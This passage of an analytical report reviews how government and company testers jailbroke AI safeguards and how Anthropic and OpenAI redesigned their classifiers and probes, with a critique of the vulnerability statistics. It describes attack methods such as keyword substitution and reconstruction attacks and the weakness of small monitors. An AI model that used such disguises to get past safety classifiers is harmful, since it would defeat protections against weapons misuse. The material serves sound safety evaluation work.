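The companies wrote both September posts and had an interest in presenting the collaboration as a success. Davies confirms that UK AISI found attacks at both companies and helped fix them, but the two agencies' short statements add no detail about the attacks.

Neither company published the prompts, which is reasonable because a universal jailbreak could still work on another company's system with the same weakness after the original was patched. It is harder to justify that neither reported how often each attack worked before and after the fix, since they could have done so without explaining how to carry it out. Readers therefore know that Anthropic improved its detection of ciphers, but not whether the attack's success rate fell from, say, 90% to 1% or only to 60%.

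UK AISI may hold some of the missing figures. But it keeps much of its research private and shares it only with certain companies and government agencies, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). It also cannot order a company to publish the results or fix a flaw.

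## Whether the repairs held: comparisons of classifiers and later government tests

In January 2026 Anthropic published some of the measurements missing from its September account. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham and colleagues describe a redesign of the classifiers and report how often bounty hunters broke each version. They thank US CAISI and UK AISI for attacking versions of the system, but don't say that either body's findings led to the redesign. They also give no success rates for the government testers' attacks.

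### Judging the answer together with the prompt

The redesign responds to two kinds of attack that got past the separate input and output classifiers. One was the reconstruction attack, which Anthropic had already mentioned in September. The other was output obfuscation, which included keyword substitution. Attackers had the model replace the names of sensitive chemicals with harmless terms, such as "food flavorings" for reagents. Others used metaphors and riddles for the same purpose.

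An exchange classifier first scores the prompt alone, as an input classifier would. It then scores the answer a few tokens at a time as the model writes it, using the whole conversation each time. When the answer uses the name of a flavouring as a code word, the classifier's input therefore includes the message that defined the code.

Cunningham and colleagues expected the same change to help against reconstruction attacks. A request scattered through a long piece of code may look harmless until the model starts to reassemble it, and the result often resembles the ciphers that Anthropic already trains its classifiers to block.

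The classifier still has to decode the substituted keywords. In the first test, Anthropic built it from Claude Haiku 3.5, a small model, and used it to guard the much more capable Claude Opus 4. A substitution that Opus could decode and Haiku could not might still get through. The UK AI Security Institute had pointed out this problem with weak monitors.

Anthropic made the exchange classifier by giving its ordinary input classifier the model's answers as well as the prompts, without training it specially for the new task. It replaced a smaller model that had been checking the answers, so some of any improvement may have come from using a larger model. The new arrangement also cost about 50% more to run.

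### Screening with the model's own activations

Most conversations have nothing to do with weapons, so running a large classifier on all of them wastes compute. Anthropic's next version was a cascade in which a small classifier screened every exchange and passed about 10% to a larger one, which decided whether to block. Frequent false alarms from the small classifier were acceptable because they only led to a second check. Together with newer models and more efficient software, the cascade reduced compute by a factor of 5.4 compared with the single exchange classifier.

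The final version replaced the small classifier with a linear probe. As a language model processes each token, it produces long lists of numbers called activations, which it uses to work out what to write next. A probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability of harm:

```
probability of harm = σ(weights · activations + constant)
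```

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The probe adds almost no computation because the model has to compute the activations anyway. In an example from Cunningham and colleagues, a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, while a small separate classifier needs about 8 billion.

Like the first output classifier, the probe has to score unfinished answers, although each training example has a single label for the whole answer. A harmful answer may begin with several harmless sentences. Ordinary training would penalise the probe for scoring those sentences as harmless, and push it towards an uncertain score for any opening that harmful and harmless answers share. Anthropic's training method gives most weight to the points that the probe scores as most likely to be harmful, so the probe can score the opening as harmless without much penalty. The method also averages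 the scores over 16 tokens, so that one odd word doesn't cause an answer to be flagged.

In the production system, the probe passes about 5.5% of exchanges to a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5. The final score weights the probe at 55% and the classifier at 45%. Cunningham and colleagues tested this kind of combination on about 7,000 exchanges from attackers whose work they had not used in training. It did better than either part alone, apparently because the two tended to make different mistakes.

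There is good reason to expect probes to help against keyword substitution, because a model must keep track of what "food flavorings" stands for to give a useful answer, and that information may be present in its activations even when every visible word is innocent. Anthropic argues more generally that attackers find it much harder to manipulate a model's internal representations than its output. But the paper has no separate results for substitution or role-play framing, so the benefit against substitution remains a plausible expectation.

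### How much the vulnerability counts show

To compare the systems, Anthropic asked bounty hunters to get answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to at least six of the eight questions and each of those answers scored at least half as much as an answer from a model without safeguards. They divided the number of these vulnerabilities by the number of queries.

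| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Queries | Rate per 100,000 queries | Running cost (old system = 100) | Refusals in normal use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 1.87 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.89 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 0.88 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Production system with probe | 1 | 198,000 | 0.51 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

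The rate of vulnerabilities per query fell by about half with the exchange classifier and by almost three-quarters with the production system, but the counts are small. At the old system's rate, 226,000 queries would have produced about four vulnerabilities, and the exchange classifier had two.

A rough calculation, which is not Anthropic's, shows how easily chance could produce that difference. Suppose the two systems were equally hard to break. Together they had 15 vulnerabilities in 921,000 queries, and the exchange classifier received 24.5% of those queries. Each vulnerability would then have a 24.5% chance of being found in the exchange classifier, and the probability that it had two or fewer of the 15 is:

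```
0.755^15 + 15 × 0.245 × 0.755^14 + 105 × 0.245^2 × 0.755^13 ≈ 0.25
```

An exchange classifier no better than the old system would do at least this well about one time in four. The same calculation gives a probability of about 0.11 for the two-stage cascade and 0.15 for the production system. None of these results would normally count as convincing evidence of an improvement. Pooling the three newer systems gives 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries and a probability of about 0.045, which is more encouraging, but the systems have different designs and were pooled only after the results were known.

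The true uncertainty is larger because the calculation treats every query as an independent chance of success. A bounty hunter may send thousands of queries while developing one attack, and one talented person can find several vulnerabilities.

The tests differed in other ways. The old system guarded Claude Sonnet 3.7, the exchange classifier and the cascade guarded Claude Opus 4, and the production system guarded Claude Sonnet 4.5. Cunningham and colleagues doubt that the change from Sonnet 3.7 to Opus 4 mattered much, because earlier work suggested that robustness depends mainly on the classifiers. For the last two systems, they replaced four of the eight questions, raised the top reward to $35,000, and paid more for universal attacks and less for partial ones. They also gave participants the old questions and grading checklists, which should have helped them.

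The measured rate could also have fallen because participants no longer had to spend credits on queries. If they sent more careless queries as a result, the total number of queries would have risen faster than the number of serious attempts, lowering the rate without making the system safer.

The times to discovery show the same pattern as the rates and rest on equally little data. Four attacks got the old system to answer all eight questions, after an average of 27 hours' work by the participants' own estimates. One attack got all eight answers past the exchange classifier, after 100 hours. None did so against the production system in an estimated 1,736 hours of attempts.

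Anthropic says that last result means no universal jailbreak was found. But the paper defines a universal jailbreak as one that consistently works on a majority of the questions. The one high-risk vulnerability in the production system drew answers to at least six of the eight, so it seems to qualify. Anthropic's claim holds only if a universal jailbreak has to work on all eight.

The two-stage cascade also passed that stricter test in the bounty, but experts outside the bounty still found universal jailbreaks in it. These experts, whom the paper doesn't name, needed substantial effort and automated tools. I take their success as stronger evidence than any of the rates, because it shows that a system can pass a bounty and still have flaws that better-equipped attackers can find.

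The savings are much better established. The production system costs about a twenty-eighth as much to run as the old one. Anthropic also says that refusals of harmless queries fell by 87%, from the 0.38% reported for the first classifiers to 0.05%. Most of that drop came before the redesign, since a later version of Anthropic's two-classifier system already refused only 0.073% of traffic. Still, a company can afford to run a classifier this cheap on all its traffic, which may do more for safety than a modest gain in robustness.

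### What disguises cost the attacker

An attack that gets past every classifier can still be of little use if it makes the model's answers worse. Cunningham and colleagues tested two attacks that split up the request and obfuscated the output. They had Claude Opus 4 answer GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, with and without each attack. Its score fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one attack and to 49% under the other. Guessing would score about 25%, since each question has four options.

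These figures don't measure how much keyword substitution degrades a model's answers, and nobody has published that measurement for these classifiers. The "food flavorings" substitution works because a reader needs the prompt to understand it, and neither attack used a code of that kind. Substitution could well degrade answers less than these attacks did, because the model can still write ordinary sentences and only has to remember what a few words mean. With a long list of substitutions, it might begin to make mistakes, and a mistake in a chemical procedure could be serious.

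The model scored about two-thirds of its normal score under one attack and less than half under the other. This difference matters more than either score because it means an attacker who keeps experimenting can probably find a disguise that lowers the score less. Cunningham and colleagues draw the same conclusion.

### Later tests of biological safeguards

The best evidence of progress from a government tester is still the UK AI Security Institute's comparison of two unnamed systems. Its experts took minutes to break the first and hours to break the second. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* reports that the institute's February 2026 automated attack then produced universal jailbreaks against both Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers and OpenAI's input classifier for GPT-5. The jailbreaks were tested on questions about biological misuse.

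After that, most of the published results on biology come from the companies and private testers. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026) reports that expert red-teamers could get the model itself to fail with sustained effort, but that the monitor identified the important jailbreaks. The final safeguards blocked every serious biological jailbreak that OpenAI had verified. The card's account of these tests doesn't name a government body.

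By July OpenAI had also changed the first tier of its monitor, the topic classifier, which an attacker might have got past by replacing biological terms. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes additional topic classifiers that read the model's activations. If either the original or the new kind detects biology, the text goes to the reasoning model. This should make keyword substitution harder for the same reason as Anthropic's probe, although OpenAI doesn't present it as a response to substitution. The two larger GPT-5.6 models, Sol and Terra, have the new classifiers, but the smallest, Luna, does not.

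OpenAI now reports recall for the two tiers working together, whereas in July 2025 it reported a separate figure for each. The GPT-5.6 system caught 94.8% of a set of difficult biological cases. The combined figure is more useful than the separate ones, but it can't be used to measure improvement since 2025 because the cases are different.

SecureBio, a private organisation, tested the next major model, GPT-6 Astra. The safeguarded version refused 82.9% of the biological requests it should have refused, compared with 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). GPT-6 Astra also answered fewer of the harmless requests (95.3%, compared with 99%), so some of the gain may come from greater caution.

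### Later tests of cyber safeguards

The detailed results from later government tests mostly concern hacking. They don't transfer directly to biological safeguards, because ordinary security work and attacks can involve the same steps, which makes them harder for a classifier to tell apart. The GPT-5.6 monitor caught 80.6% of difficult cyber cases, well below its rate for biology.

UK AISI developed a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards in six hours of expert work. It worked on every malicious query OpenAI had supplied, including in long tasks where the model acts as an agent. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but the version it gave UK AISI had a configuration problem, so the testers could not verify that the final safeguards worked before the model went on sale.

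For GPT-5.6, the two teams went through several rounds of attack and repair, much as they had in 2025, and UK AISI again had access to the monitor's reasoning. UK AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round before the July 2026 launch, often within hours. Some let the model carry out long tasks such as developing exploits. OpenAI worked on fixing each reported jailbreak, but UK AISI expects further testing to find similar ones. The repairs may have stopped individual attacks, but a team with the same access could soon build another.

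The disguises in these attacks also seem to have had little effect on the model's performance. UK AISI's jailbreaks appeared to preserve its performance on public hacking benchmarks. OpenAI measured the effect of a universal jailbreak that it had found using its own automated methods. With blocking switched off, the model solved 83.0% of tasks on CyberGym, a cybersecurity benchmark, with the jailbreak and 83.6% without it. With the safeguards on, the attack initially succeeded on 10.0% of tasks, and on none after further repairs.

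This before-and-after figure, of a kind neither company gave in September 2025, shows that OpenAI fixed that particular attack. It provides little evidence about variants, which UK AISI's experience suggests are the main problem.

The evidence on Anthropic's cyber safeguards is more favourable but less detailed. In June 2026, after Amazon researchers reported a way round the safeguards on Claude Fable 5, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless coding requests. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Anthropic published this while announcing that the US government had lifted export controls on the model, so it had a strong incentive to emphasise the praise. Anthropic gives no figures for CAISI's tests,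 such as the hours spent or the number of attacks tried, so CAISI's assessment can't be compared with UK AISI's results at OpenAI.

### Government testing in late 2026

The jailbreak testing section of the GPT-6 Astra card, from September 2026, names SecureBio and mentions four private red-teaming organisations, but no government tester. The four found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's severity criteria. OpenAI's own searches found new jailbreaks that produced help with developing exploits, and it says it has implemented mitigations. The model's refusal training had improved a great deal. On a fixed set of attacks about severe biological harm, Astra resisted 98.2% and GPT-5.6 Sol 10.3%. OpenAI had generated those attacks to break earlier models, so the older model's score was bound to be low.

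UK AISI did not take part in the pre-release tests of Claude Mythos 5.1, reportedly the first time it had missed them for an Anthropic model (Kelly, 2026, *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*). Neither side has said that the collaboration is over. Mythos 5.1 is for vetted organisations and permits work that the public version, Fable 5.1, blocks, so UK AISI's absence more clearly affects testing of what the model can do than testing of the public safeguards. Ticong notes that a later review by the institute could still find problems, but not in time for Anthropic to fix them before launch.

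Anthropic has since released Claude Fable 5.2, on 9 November 2026, with safeguards for both cybersecurity and biology (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). The January vulnerability counts and CAISI's June verdict both concern earlier systems.
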